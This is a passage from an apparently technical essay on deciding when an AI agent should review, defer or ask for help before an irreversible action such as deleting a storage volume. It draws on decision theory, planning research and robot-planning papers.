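A weak review is worth doing only within a narrow range of risk. If the risk is lower, the agent should delete the volume without a review. If it is higher, the agent should keep the volume, because even a clean result would leave too much risk. With L = 1,000 and d below about 0.054, a review is not worth doing at any level of risk. A large loss can therefore justify dropping an action without justifying postponing it. In the earlier example, the probability of live backups was 0.02. For a review that would catch them only half the time, the upper limit of the range is 0.017, so the agent should keep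 the volume.

### Where q and d could come from

When q is small, the break-even rule is approximately q × d × L > 0.5. The agent needs only rough estimates of q, d and L, but it cannot get them from the same model whose gaps they describe.

An agent can't predict which contingency it will discover next, but agents seem to learn which situations are likely to bring discoveries, as Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). A log of past surprises is the most direct evidence of this likelihood. In the earlier example, the chance that a storage operation destroys the only backups, estimated from such a log, was 0.00075. With L = 1,000, that justifies a review only if d, the chance that the review finds the problem, is above about two thirds.

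To rule out a 0.001 rate of serious surprises with 95% confidence, an agent would need a log of about 3,000 deletions without one, all similar to the present deletion. With L = 1,000 and d = 0.5, an unnecessary review loses 0.5, while skipping a review when q is 0.01 loses about 4.5 on average. An agent that knows q only to within a factor of ten should therefore usually lean toward reviewing.

Designers could estimate d by giving the agent test volumes that have a use its instructions don't mention, and counting how many of these uses its reviews find. This would probably overestimate d, because designers can plant only the contingencies they have thought of. If a second copy of the same model does the review, d may be close to zero for the contingencies that both copies omit. Asking the person who created the volume can raise d far more than doubling the agent's thinking time does.

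### Valuing an outcome that the agent cannot describe

The loss L is harder to estimate because the agent has to value an outcome it can't describe. The philosopher Laurie Paul argues that rational choice fails in a related case, because someone who has never been a parent cannot know what being one is like and so may lack what they need to evaluate the choice. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, agree that this gap in knowledge is unusual but deny that it makes rational choice impossible.

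They describe Paul's case as anticipated awareness growth. The person doesn't just lack knowledge of which outcome will follow but can't list all the possible outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson represent this with a column labeled "??" in the decision table, the catch-all state again. Their principle for filling in the column is *Awareness Reflection*. If the agent knew how it would value an outcome after becoming more aware, with no other change that made its judgment worse, it should value the outcome that way now. In symbols,

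v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E)),

where f(E) is the outcome of option f in event E, v is the agent's present valuation, and v⁺ is the more aware one. The agent usually doesn't know v⁺. If it is sure that its awareness will grow, expects its probabilities for the listed events and "??" to stay the same, and doesn't care for its own sake which valuation it ends up with, it can use the average:

v(f(E)) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(f(E)).

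An agent about to delete the volume could estimate how someone who had seen many such deletions go wrong would value the outcome in which something unforeseen applied. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that this person would judge the unforeseen thing harmless, so that deletion is still worth 10, and a 10% chance that they would value the outcome at −1,000. The weighted average is 9 − 100 = −91.

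Awareness Reflection gives the value of acting without a review, but valuing the review itself requires the whole range of judgments the agent might reach, not just their average. An agent that finds the contingency will keep the volume only if the contingency is harmful, so finding it is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 91 if the agent kept the volume in every case. L in the break-even formula is therefore 100.

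The average also fails if awareness growth would change the probabilities along with the values. Suppose two more aware valuations are equally likely. On one, the unforeseen event has a probability of 0.001 and a value of −100; on the other, it has a probability of 0.019 and a value of −1,900. Multiplying the average probability by the average value gives 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. But the event's average contribution to the expected value is −18.1, because the event is more probable on the valuation where it is worse. Steele and Stefánsson's more general principle multiplies probability by value within each valuation and then averages the products. They defend it by arguing that an agent who violates it can be led through a series of choices to a sure loss.

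Paul could reply that an agent with no idea what an experience is like has no basis for assigning probabilities to its own later judgments. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the agent can observe similar people who have had the experience, and can use its own record in similar decisions. They take the second suggestion from Grant and Quiggin, in whose version the unexpected sometimes happens and is always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to consider narrower classes of decisions. In a change of career, for example, surprises may be moderately good about as often as moderately bad.

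The alternative is to let the value express fear or excitement about the unknown, as Karni and Vierø do. Steele and Stefánsson call this a last resort, because it replaces the content of the unknown outcome with a feeling about being surprised. For deferral they have the better of the argument. An agent's general taste for novelty is no guide to whether deletion or inspection is the riskier way to find out. (The single v\* of Halpern and colleagues has the same weakness.)

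But the inductive answer is weakest where deferral matters most. Ten mild surprises in past deletions are little evidence about a loss that occurs once in a thousand deletions, and that rare loss can account for most of the average loss. Steele and Stefánsson also concede that their principle may rarely apply, since it covers only valuations that the agent can already imagine having. An agent with a sensible comparison class can use the principle to set L, but it still needs q and d from elsewhere.

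### The cost of missed chances

So far the review has cost 1 and nothing else has changed while the agent waited. Often something does: a release slips, a price rises, or the only engineer who knows the system goes home. If waiting costs a further k on average, the break-even becomes

q > (0.5 + k) / (dL − 0.5).

With L = 1,000 and d = 0.5, a k of 2 raises the break-even from 0.001 to 0.005. If k is above about 4.2, the review is not the best choice at any value of q, and the agent should either delete the volume at once or keep it.

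Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, study decisions in which information improves while options run out. Their model, a *maturing Markov decision process*, has a series of stages. At each new stage, the agent keeps what it knew, learns something more, and permanently loses at least one action. Available actions that will be gone at the next stage are *expiring*, and the rest are *persistent*. Ending the stage counts as an expiring action.

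The main theorem compares three ways of handling the persistent actions:

- J_now is the value of choosing the best persistent action and taking it now.
- J_delay is the value of choosing one now but taking it at the next stage.
- J_adapt is the value of waiting for the new information, then choosing one and taking it.

The information gain is δ = J_adapt − J_delay, which is never negative. The delay cost c is an upper limit on what the agent loses by postponing any fixed persistent action. If c ≤ δ, some expiring action is optimal now, so the agent can leave every persistent action for later. This is because ending the stage is worth at least J_adapt, which is at least J_now + δ − c. When c ≤ δ, this bound is at least J_now, so ending the stage is at least as good as any persistent action.

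Suppose an agent can delete the volume today or tomorrow, and a report overnight will show whether a test system uses it. An engineer can answer questions until five o'clock today. Deleting is a persistent option, and asking the engineer is an expiring one. The report has an information gain of 0.5. If a day's delay causes a loss of at most 0.2, the agent needs to decide today only whether to ask the engineer. If the delay could cause a loss of 1, the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent can leave the deletion until tomorrow.

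A second theorem covers cases where delay carries a penalty. The agent considers all the expiring actions, plus any persistent action worth more than the best expiring one. By itself, this rule nearly restates the definition of an optimal action. It becomes useful when the agent can calculate limits on these values with little computation and discard any persistent action whose highest possible value is no greater than that of a known expiring plan.

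The theorem's assumptions are strong. Every persistent action that the agent can take now must still be possible at the next stage, and expired actions never return. The delay cost c must include every effect of waiting on later rewards and opportunities, so c may not be zero even when there is no fee for waiting. The agent must also be able to calculate or bound δ and c, which requires a model of what the next stage will reveal. If that model leaves out a contingency, δ will too, and c will not include harms from waiting that the agent didn't foresee. The theorem can therefore be used to organize known trade-offs, but not to show that an agent has overlooked something.

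The experiments also test whether removing persistent actions from early stages helps an agent learn. In one task, the agent orders stock from a cheap supplier, who takes orders only on Monday, or a more expensive one, who takes them on Monday or Thursday. A better forecast arrives before Thursday. A learner that could use the more expensive supplier only on Thursday earned 2,514 on average, compared with 2,382 for an unrestricted learner. Waiting carried no penalty in this task because that supplier's price and delivery date were the same on both days.

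Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge to late orders. In their calculations of the best possible plans for the final ordering week, always waiting begins to lose value at a surcharge of about 0.54 per unit. In full runs, however, the learner that always waited beat the unrestricted learner by 210 at a surcharge of 1 and fell behind only at 2.5. Having fewer options made learning easier, which at the lower surcharge outweighed the loss from excluding some good early orders. At a surcharge of 3, a version that kept the early orders its bounds couldn't rule out beat always waiting by 22.3 in the final week, but beat the unrestricted learner by only 1.6.

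Results from a cash-management task with five accounts support the same reading. The restriction improved a trained policy by 118 and even a random one by 70, while an optimizer that planned from the forecasts made identical transfers with and without it. Agents that plan poorly seem to get most of the benefit, although the optimizer also gained 10 in a network with ten accounts.

The agent searched a maze for treasure. Ending a stage gave it another clue to the treasure's location but also caused a rockfall that closed rooms for good. In the larger maze, agents with unrestricted policies ended the first stage early in 70% of runs, compared with 8.8% for those with restricted policies. The unrestricted agents collected fewer than half as many chests while the rewards were highest. They waited too readily for more clues and lost access to rooms as a result.

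### When waiting cannot be undone

According to the OECD's account of quasi-option value, both the benefits at stake and the cost of a policy can be irreversible. A fishing fleet built for one purpose is hard to convert to another, so investing in it closes off some options even if the aim is to keep others open. The usual argument for caution, which treats acting as permanent and waiting as temporary, doesn't account for this.

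An agent can face the same problem when it discovers that an access token has leaked. Revoking the token may permanently break a service, but leaving it active may let an intruder copy customer records. If the chance of such a copy during the review is 0.001 and the loss would be 1,000, the delay cost k rises by 1 and the break-even q triples, from 0.001 to 0.003. Since either choice can close off options, the agent can't decide between them just by labeling one "irreversible".

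What an agent's model leaves out can also make waiting worse. The agent may not know that an intruder is already inside, or that the logs it needs will be erased at midnight. A review can reduce the unknown risk of acting by finding dangers before the agent acts, but the agent is exposed to the unknown risk of waiting during the review. If the agent has as much reason to expect an unforeseen disaster from waiting as from acting, the gaps in its model are no reason to defer.

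Deleting the storage volume is much riskier than keeping it for another day, which preserves its contents and lets the agent delete it tomorrow. To justify deleting it now, the agent would need a specific reason to expect serious harm from the delay. With the leaked token, the agent can look for an intermediate step, such as restricting what the token can do, to limit the damage from waiting while it finds out what revoking the token would break.

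## What to review before acting, in what order and for how long

The break-even calculation shows whether a review is worth doing, but an agent about to delete a storage volume also has to choose what to check. It could read the documentation, list the volume's contents, search its log of past surprises or write to the person who set up the volume. It rarely has time for all of these, and it can't wait until it is sure it has missed nothing, because no search can establish that.

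### A review procedure

The procedure below takes a proposed action, the agent's model and a budget that the designer sets in advance.

```
REVIEW(action, model, budget)
 1  if the agent can easily undo the action and sees no warning sign:
 2      return action
 3  candidates = preconditions that the agent has not confirmed
               + answers to "what would make this action a mistake?"
               + past surprises from similar actions
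 4  loop:
 5      for each check that the agent can undo and afford:
 6          value = (chance it changes the choice) x (loss avoided) - cost
 7      if no check has a positive value: leave the loop
 8      run the check with the highest value per unit of cost
 9      subtract its cost from the budget
10      revise the model and record the result
11      add any new candidates that the result suggests
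12      if the model now favors another action:
            return REVIEW(that action, model, budget)
13  if a required precondition is still unconfirmed:
14      return "defer", with a person to ask or a date to look again
15  return action
```

Line 1 determines whether a review starts, line 3 generates things to check, and lines 5 to 8 rank them. The loop ends when no check that fits the remaining budget is worth running. Running out of budget doesn't permit the agent to delete. If it was required to confirm what the volume holds and couldn't, it defers. The steps draw on separate areas of research, so evidence for one step isn't evidence that the whole procedure works.

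### What reopens a settled plan

An agent that has decided to delete a volume normally stops asking whether it should. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, explain that this is usually sensible because deliberation takes time and the world can change in the meantime. An agent with limited time therefore treats its plans as commitments and uses them to narrow what it thinks about.

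In their architecture, a *means-end reasoner* proposes ways to complete the unfinished parts of existing plans, and an *opportunity analyzer* proposes options in response to changes the agent perceives. A *compatibility filter* then removes every option that conflicts with an existing plan, and the agent weighs only the rest. Alongside the filter, a *filter override* holds a list of conditions important enough to reopen a plan. If a conflicting option meets one of them, the agent weighs that option against the part of the plan it conflicts with, and may still decide to keep the plan.

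Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot sent to repair a faulty video display. Rosie brings a replacement tube, then finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and concludes, after a complicated comparison, that repair is slightly better, but the comparison takes more time than repair saves. In a third version, Rosie ignores a slightly better spare tube, which is a mistake only if comparing the tubes would have been quick.

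No override can entirely avoid both wasted deliberation and missed changes. If it reopened plans exactly when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could adopt the new option each time without deliberating. A designer who reduces one kind of mistake therefore has to accept more of the other. For the storage volume, where a missed backup is far worse than an unnecessary review, the override should favor reopening the plan.

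The architecture has a gap when an agent's model is incomplete. The filter would let the agent consider reading the documentation, because reading it doesn't conflict with a plan to delete the volume. But no component is likely to propose reading it. The means-end reasoner looks for ways to carry out the deletion, and the opportunity analyzer proposes options only when the agent perceives a change. Line 1 of the procedure therefore starts a review when an action is hard to undo, even if the agent has noticed nothing unusual.

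Later researchers tried to specify the override more exactly. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette tested one in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Their override reopened the plan if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current target. Cariani (2024), in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, objects that this rule is too closely tied to one game. An override could instead compare how desirable the two options are overall, but that comparison is itself deliberation, so the agent would save no effort.

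Cariani's solution is to compare options on one dimension at a time, using only dimensions that the agent can assess at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders if, on at least one such dimension i,

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ is the option's score on that dimension and τᵢ is a threshold for it. The alternative must also answer the same question as the current plan, such as "what should happen to this volume?"

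Reversibility is a dimension of this kind if an agent's tools are labeled by how easily it can undo each action. Detaching a volume scores far higher on reversibility than deleting it, so the override makes the agent reconsider, even though deletion saves more in storage fees. The agent then weighs reversibility against the savings and may still delete the volume.

The override does not depend on dimensions that the agent would have to work out, and Cariani thinks this is right because plans would otherwise lose their stability. This is a serious limit for an agent with an incomplete model, since "destroys the only backups" is not among the dimensions it knows. Considering reversibility can partly make up for the missing dimension, because an action's irreversibility gives the agent a reason to look again whatever the danger turns out to be. Cariani's proposal is theoretical and has not yet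 been compared with rival rules in simulation.

### Proposing what the model lacks and testing it

During a review, the agent needs possibilities to check, including some that its model doesn't contain. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply them in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*. Their HUME system controls a household robot that starts with a map of the furniture and a list of actions with their known preconditions and effects. The robot's initial model doesn't include where smaller objects are, what they are like, or what some switches and buttons do.

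HUME works in a loop:

1. It translates the instruction into a formal goal and lists everything in the goal that its model lacks.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, proposes hypotheses to fill the gaps. A hypothesis can say that an object exists somewhere ("there is a plate in the fridge"), that it has some attribute ("the plate is orange"), or that an action has some effect ("this button turns on the kitchen light"). It also gives the conditions for a test. To check the plate's color, the robot must first be holding it.
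3. A conventional planner adds the hypotheses to the model, marked "unknown", and finds a cheap sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Tests count as actions. An action that involves an untested hypothesis costs 10 where it would otherwise cost 1, which encourages the planner to test early.
4. The robot carries out the plan. At each test, an object detector or a model that interprets images judges whether the hypothesis is true.
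5. If it is true, HUME adds the fact to its model. If it is false, HUME records that, asks for new hypotheses and plans again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

In one trial, a robot was told to bring a zero-sugar drink to a table. It guessed that there was one in the refrigerator, but when it picked up a can there, it saw that it was the regular version. It then found the right one on the kitchen island. In another demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost for 40 seconds without knowing how much time the "increase" button added. It guessed 10 seconds, pressed the button, saw the display rise by 5, and used the corrected figure for the rest of the task.

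Xiao and colleagues compared six planners on three sets of tasks. Three used conventional planning and three used a language model to write the plan. Within each group, one planner had no hypotheses, one treated hypotheses as facts, and one treated them as uncertain and tested them.

| Setting | What the agent did not know | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated blocks | What half of the machines do to a block placed on them | 3 to 8 blocks and 3 to 8 machines |
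| Simulated houses | Where objects are, their attributes and some effects of actions | 8 tasks in 5 houses, 3 trials in each, with an average of 52 objects and 34 locations per house |
| A real home | The same | 5 tasks, 3 trials of each |

In the simulated blocks, planners without hypotheses consistently failed. Adding hypotheses raised success rates, and treating them as uncertain raised the rates further and shortened the robot's routes. The same pattern appeared in the houses, though the language-model planner gained less there. A planner that treats its guesses as facts can put the first remote control it finds into a cabinet when it was told to put away the one with a red button, or heat a fish burger when it was told to heat a chicken one.

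Testing added little planning time. In the block tasks, HUME took 7.6 seconds per loop to generate or update hypotheses and 0.25 seconds to plan, compared with 7.0 seconds for a language model that wrote plans directly. HUME also had to replan about 38.5% less often. On the real robots, planning took 7.6% of the total task time.

These results support testing guesses before relying on them, but they come from tasks where mistakes were mostly harmless. In the real home, the researchers repeated failed movements until they succeeded and put back by hand anything the robot dropped. HUME's own failures usually came from a wrong judgment at the test, sometimes because the robot's grip hid the relevant part of the object.

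HUME would need several changes before it could protect a storage volume, and the largest is to the source of its hypotheses. An instruction to serve a heated chicken burger mentions the burger, the chicken and the heating, so HUME can draw its questions from those words. An instruction to delete an unused volume doesn't mention backups. HUME checks what must be true for its plan to succeed, but a review must also check whether the plan could succeed and still cause harm, which is the purpose of the question in line 3 of the procedure.

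The planner also assumes that every hypothesis will pass its test and deals with failures as they occur, which works if the robot can respond to a failure by walking to another table. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a test can itself trap the robot, for example if it goes through an unknown door that it cannot reopen from the other side. Line 5 of the procedure therefore allows only checks that the agent can undo.

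HUME doesn't test every hypothesis. It adds 9 to the planning cost of an action on an object with an untested hypothesis, so if the plan includes only one such action, the planner will skip any test that adds more than 9. HUME can instead make confirming every hypothesis part of the goal, which is better before an irreversible action. The language model can also mark a hypothesis as needing no test, such as the assumption that a toaster toasts. It may wrongly do the same for the assumption that deleting a staging volume affects only staging.

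### Which check comes first

HUME's planner orders its tests by how cheaply they fit into the plan, and gives no weight to how bad each possible mistake would be. A better ranking needs the value of each check. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard approach in 1991, and Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, review it alongside two others. At every moment, the agent either acts or thinks further, depending on which has the higher expected value. The *value of a computation* is

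expected value of the action chosen after it − expected value of the action chosen now − cost of the time it takes.

A computation that can't change the agent's choice is a waste of time. Recalculating the value of deletion as 9.4000 instead of 9.4, for example, won't help it decide. But a computation can be useful even without new data. The agent can add a possible state to its model just by asking what else a volume might hold.

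Calculating this value exactly could take longer than the computation itself. Russell and Wefald simplify by assessing each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This undervalues checks that are useful only together. Suppose the documentation explains which tag marks a backup volume, and the volume's record shows its tags. Reading either alone wouldn't change the agent's choice, but reading both might, so the agent should rank the pair as a single check.

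Suppose the agent is considering four checks on the storage volume, each for a different problem. If any check finds a problem, the agent keeps the volume.

| Check | Chance of finding a problem | Loss avoided | Cost | Net value | Loss avoided per unit of cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Read the page on deletion | 0.002 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Ask the volume's creator | 0.010 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
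| List attached systems | 0.010 | 50 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Run the same model again | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The last check isn't worth running. If the agent is certain to have time for the other three, it should run them in order of their chance of finding a problem per unit of cost, highest first, because finding a problem ends the review. It should therefore list attached systems, then read the page, then ask the creator. The order hardly matters, however, because most reviews find nothing and the agent runs all three checks. The average cost is 3.66 in this order and 3.69 in the table's order.

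The order matters much more if something might cut the review short. An agent that has to stop after spending 0.5 avoids an expected loss of 2 if it reads the page, but only 0.5 if it lists attached systems. Since an agent often can't be sure of finishing, line 8 ranks checks by the loss they avoid per unit of cost.

An agent can also use spare time to prepare for problems before they arise. In 1989, Mark Boddy and Thomas Dean proposed an approach to this that Schut and Wooldridge call continuous deliberation scheduling. The agent has a procedure for responding to each kind of event, and each procedure gives better results the longer it runs. The agent divides its time among them to get the best overall result.

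Suppose the agent has four minutes before it must delete something. It can use each minute to prepare either to restore lost data, which it has a 0.02 chance of having to do, or to reconnect a service, which it has a 0.2 chance of having to do. If the data must be restored, the first minute of preparation reduces the loss by 300, and each further minute reduces it by half as much as the one before. Multiplying by 0.02 gives expected gains of 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75. If the service must be reconnected, the first minute reduces the loss by 20, with the same halving, so the expected gains are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. The four largest gains are 6, 4, 3 and 2, so the agent should spend two minutes on each task.

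This schedule covers only the events on the agent's list. For unlisted events, the agent does better with preparations that help in many cases, such as a separate, tested backup.

### When more searching stops helping

Each check that finds nothing lowers the chance that something is missing, and so lowers the value of the next check. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the volume has an unlisted use, that deleting it would then lose 1,000 units of value, and that each round of review uses up 1 unit and has a 0.5 chance of finding the use if it exists. The first round has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units. If it finds nothing, the chance of an unlisted use falls to about 0.005, and the expected benefit of the second round is 2.5 units. The third round's is 1.3 and the fourth's is 0.6, so the agent should stop after three rounds because the fourth would use up more value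 than it is expected to save.

The calculation assumes that each round is as likely to succeed as the first. A second round with the same model and documents might have only a 0.1 chance of finding what the first missed, which would make it worth 0.5, less than it costs. Asking the volume's creator, at a cost of 2, would still be worthwhile if it had a 0.5 chance of success, so the agent should try a different source before giving up.

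In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) prove that much depends on how the chance of discovery declines. Their agent is in an ordinary Markov decision process and can see which state it is in, but it doesn't know all the actions available there. A special *explore* action leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action. D(j, t) is the chance that the tth attempt to explore succeeds, given that j actions remain undiscovered and every earlier attempt has failed.

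The agent plays *near-optimally* if its average reward ends up as close to the best available as the designer likes, with a probability as close to one as the designer likes. Whether it can learn to do so depends on D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, the sum of the chances of finding a single undiscovered action.

- If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, near-optimal play is impossible whenever an undiscovered action could improve on the best known policy. (If there is only one state, the condition applies to D(j, t), where j is the number of undiscovered actions.)
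- If the sum is infinite, the agent can learn to play near-optimally.
- If the sum over the first T attempts grows at least as fast as ln T, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the problem and the precision required.
- If it grows only as fast as ln(ln T + 1), the time needed is exponential.

Suppose D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1)². The chance that the agent has found nothing after t attempts is then

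(1 − 1/2²) × (1 − 1/3²) × … × (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The probability that the agent has not found the missing action is 0.75 after one attempt, 0.55 after ten and 0.505 after a hundred. However long it explores, its chance of finding the action stays below one half. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

When the discovery chances over successive attempts have an infinite sum, Halpern, Rong and Saxena's algorithm, URMAX, explores each state until those chances add up to at least ln(4N/δ), where N is an upper limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With N = 1 and δ = 0.05, the target is ln 80, or about 4.38.

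| Discovery chances | Attempts before URMAX stops exploring | Time to learn |
|---|---:|---|
| Always 0.1 | 44 | Polynomial |
| 1/(t + 1) | 121 | Polynomial |
| Adding up to ln(ln T + 1) after T attempts | About 2 × 10³⁴ | Exponential |
| 1/(t + 1)² | No number is enough | Impossible |

A constant chance of success on each attempt is realistic when the agent picks at random from a finite set of possibilities, as when it tries control settings for a helicopter. Each failed attempt to find a proof lowers the chance of success, because it makes it more likely that no proof exists. A review that has already covered the obvious sources probably resembles the proof search.

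These results assume that having more undiscovered actions doesn't make it harder to find one. A longer version of the paper (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives an example in which it does. In that example, D(j, t) is 1/(t + j), so the agent's chance of finding nothing in t attempts is j/(t + j). If the agent knows that at most ten actions are missing, 190 failures bring this chance down to 5%. If it doesn't know of any limit, there could be 1,710 missing actions, and the chance of 190 failures would then be 90%. Similarly, an uneventful search of an unfamiliar platform could mean that the platform is simple or that it is too complicated for the agent's search to find anything.

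Only part of this work applies to deferral. In the model, exploring is safe because it never changes the state, which fits a review made up of reading and asking questions. But URMAX also learns what its actions do by trying them many times, and Halpern, Rong and Saxena assume that an agent can discover a new state by reaching it and then decide what to do. Like Zhu and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX therefore doesn't suit irreversible actions. Designers can use the discovery condition to judge whether a longer search is likely to help, but they still have to base the budget for a particular deletion on what it could destroy.

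Some checks can't be finished before a decision is needed. Schut and Wooldridge give the example of MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on infections. If a laboratory needed 48 hours to confirm an infection, MYCIN couldn't decide until then, although a doctor often has to act on early signs. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, could explain why MYCIN was waiting, so the doctor could decide how to proceed. An agent that runs out of time can likewise report which check is unfinished when it hands over the decision.

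### Deciding whether to deliberate

Estimating the value of each check also takes time. The agent could first ask whether the estimate is worth making, then whether that question is worth asking, and so on without end. Treating deliberation as one more action to choose doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then has to deliberate about that choice.

One way to end the regress is to make the higher-level decision with very little computation. Cariani describes a rule that Martijn Schut and others designed for Tileworld. The agent divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of new holes it estimates have appeared since it last deliberated. It deliberates again if the result is no greater than its distance from the hole it is heading for. If the average distance is 12, there are four new holes and the target is 5 steps away, the result is 3 and the agent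 reconsiders. Cariani doubts that these numbers measure the value of deliberating, since they don't include how many points the new holes are worth, and sees the rule as a simple response to features of the environment.

A fixed rule such as "review before every deletion" may be enough. Bratman argues that people usually reconsider out of habit, and that doing so is rational if the habit is a reasonable one to have. A designer can likewise judge the rule by its results over many deletions, so the agent doesn't have to justify it each time. When review is the default, the agent gains little by thinking about whether to review. If a review takes 10 seconds, deciding whether to skip it can save at most 10 seconds. If that decision takes 1 second, deciding whether to make it can save at most 1 second.

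Fixed budgets end the regress in the same way. HUME stops after a set number of attempts, partly because Xiao and colleagues worry that the language model would give up too soon if it could declare a task impossible. URMAX calculates its exploration budget in advance from the chances of discovery.

An agent can set a fixed date for returning to a question. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in a version of Tileworld with agents that reconsidered their plans at every clock tick, after several ticks, or only after finishing their current plan. The agents that finished their plans first did best when the world changed slowly, and those that reconsidered at every tick did best when it changed very fast. Cariani expects a good override to do better than any such schedule because it responds to what has changed and not merely to the passage of time.

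This argument is convincing for opportunities that the agent can see. But a contingency missing from the agent's model may cause no change that the agent would notice, so a deferred action also needs a review date. Without one, an agent that puts off a deletion until the volume's creator replies may keep the volume indefinitely if no reply comes, even though nobody decided to keep it. If the date arrives and the agent has learned nothing new, it should try a different source or hand over the decision.

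Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. This is risky for irreversible actions because the two kinds of feedback arrive at different rates. If one review in a thousand saves the only backups, the other 999 will look fruitless, and an agent that learns from them will keep reducing its reviews until it skips the one that would have saved the backups. Designers can let the agent adjust the order of its checks and how long it spends on optional ones, but they should set the minimum review for irreversible actions themselves and not let the agent change it.

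## Worst-case rules, confidence thresholds and asking for help

The reviews described so far depend on rough estimates of how likely a gap is and how much damage it could do. A designer can instead give the agent a rule that needs fewer estimates. The agent could judge each action by its worst outcome, act only above a fixed level of confidence, or ask someone whenever a case looks unfamiliar.

### Two simple rules and the storage volume

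In the two-state model of the storage volume, the worst outcome is 0 for keeping the volume, −1 for inspecting it first and −50 for deleting it. An agent that follows a worst-case rule will therefore keep the volume for ever. Inspecting carries a penalty and may still end with the agent keeping the volume, so its worst outcome is always worse than that of doing nothing.

This protects the backups only because the model happens to include a test system that deletion would harm. Suppose the two states were "unused" and "holds old logs", and deletion was worth 10 in the first and 8 in the second. The worst outcome of deleting would then be worth 8, and an agent following the same rule would delete the volume at once.

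A 95% confidence threshold lets the agent delete the volume in the original model, because the agent is 99% sure that the volume is unused. The agent would still delete it after the missing state was added, because "unused" has a probability of 0.9702 in the three-state model. Deletion now has an expected value of −10.8, but the threshold doesn't account for how bad the other 3% could be.

With only the two original states, neither rule accounts for the backups. One keeps the volume and the other deletes it, for reasons unrelated to the real danger.

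### Worst cases over a range of probabilities

A *robust decision process* softens the worst-case rule. The agent takes a set 𝒫 of plausible transition probabilities and chooses the policy π with the best worst-case expected value:

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(π, P).

If p is the chance of a test system, deleting the volume is worth 10 − 60p and inspecting it first is worth 9 − 10p. Both values are lowest at the highest p the agent allows, so a worst-case rule compares them there. With an upper limit of 0.015, deleting is worth more, at 9.1 compared with 8.85 for inspecting. With an upper limit of 0.05, inspecting is worth more, at 8.5 compared with 7 for deleting. The agent switches to inspecting once the limit passes 0.02, which is a sensible response when the estimate of p is doubtful.

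Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, credit this approach to Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005). They object that the approach requires approximate knowledge of every transition probability. To get that knowledge from experience, an agent would have to visit the failure states that the robust policy is supposed to avoid. They also cite an experiment by Gaskett (2003) in which maximizing the worst possible return did more harm than good.

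Widening the range doesn't help with the backups, because the model contains no probability of destroying them to vary.

### A confidence threshold with a guarantee

A model that reports 95% confidence may be right much less often than that. *Conformal prediction* corrects for this using past cases that people have labelled with the right answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses this method in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot with a language-model planner should ask a person what to do.

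1. A language model proposes four possible next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks one, and KnowNo records how much probability it gave to each choice.
3. Beforehand, KnowNo has done the same for N calibration scenarios with known answers. For each, it calculated 1 minus the model's confidence in the right answer.
4. KnowNo sorts these N scores. For a tolerated failure rate ε, the cutoff q̂ is the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.
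5. In a new scenario, KnowNo keeps every choice with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks a person to choose.

With 99 calibration scenarios and ε = 0.05, the cutoff is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, KnowNo keeps every choice with a confidence of at least 0.2. An agent that gave deletion 0.60 and inspection 0.30 would keep both choices and ask for help. If it gave them 0.90 and 0.06 instead, it would keep only deletion and delete the volume without asking.

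KnowNo guarantees that the choices it keeps include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε, however poor the language model's confidence estimates are. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased toward the last two letters on the list, so KnowNo asked for help in 86% of kitchen tasks when using it, compared with 67% when using Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee requires every calibration scenario and every new one to be an independent draw from the same distribution. Steps within a task are not independent, because each action affects what the robot sees next. For longer tasks, KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one data point and scores it by the lowest confidence assigned to any correct step. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text given to the model fully describes the scene, that the robot can carry out its chosen step, and that people answer faithfully.

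KnowNo chose correct plans in 87% of tasks on a real robot in an office kitchen, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76%, since the guarantee doesn't cover faulty perception or a dropped object. In a multi-step task of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, it chose correct plans in 76% of trials, compared with 41% for the planner without help. However, it needed help in 92% of those trials.

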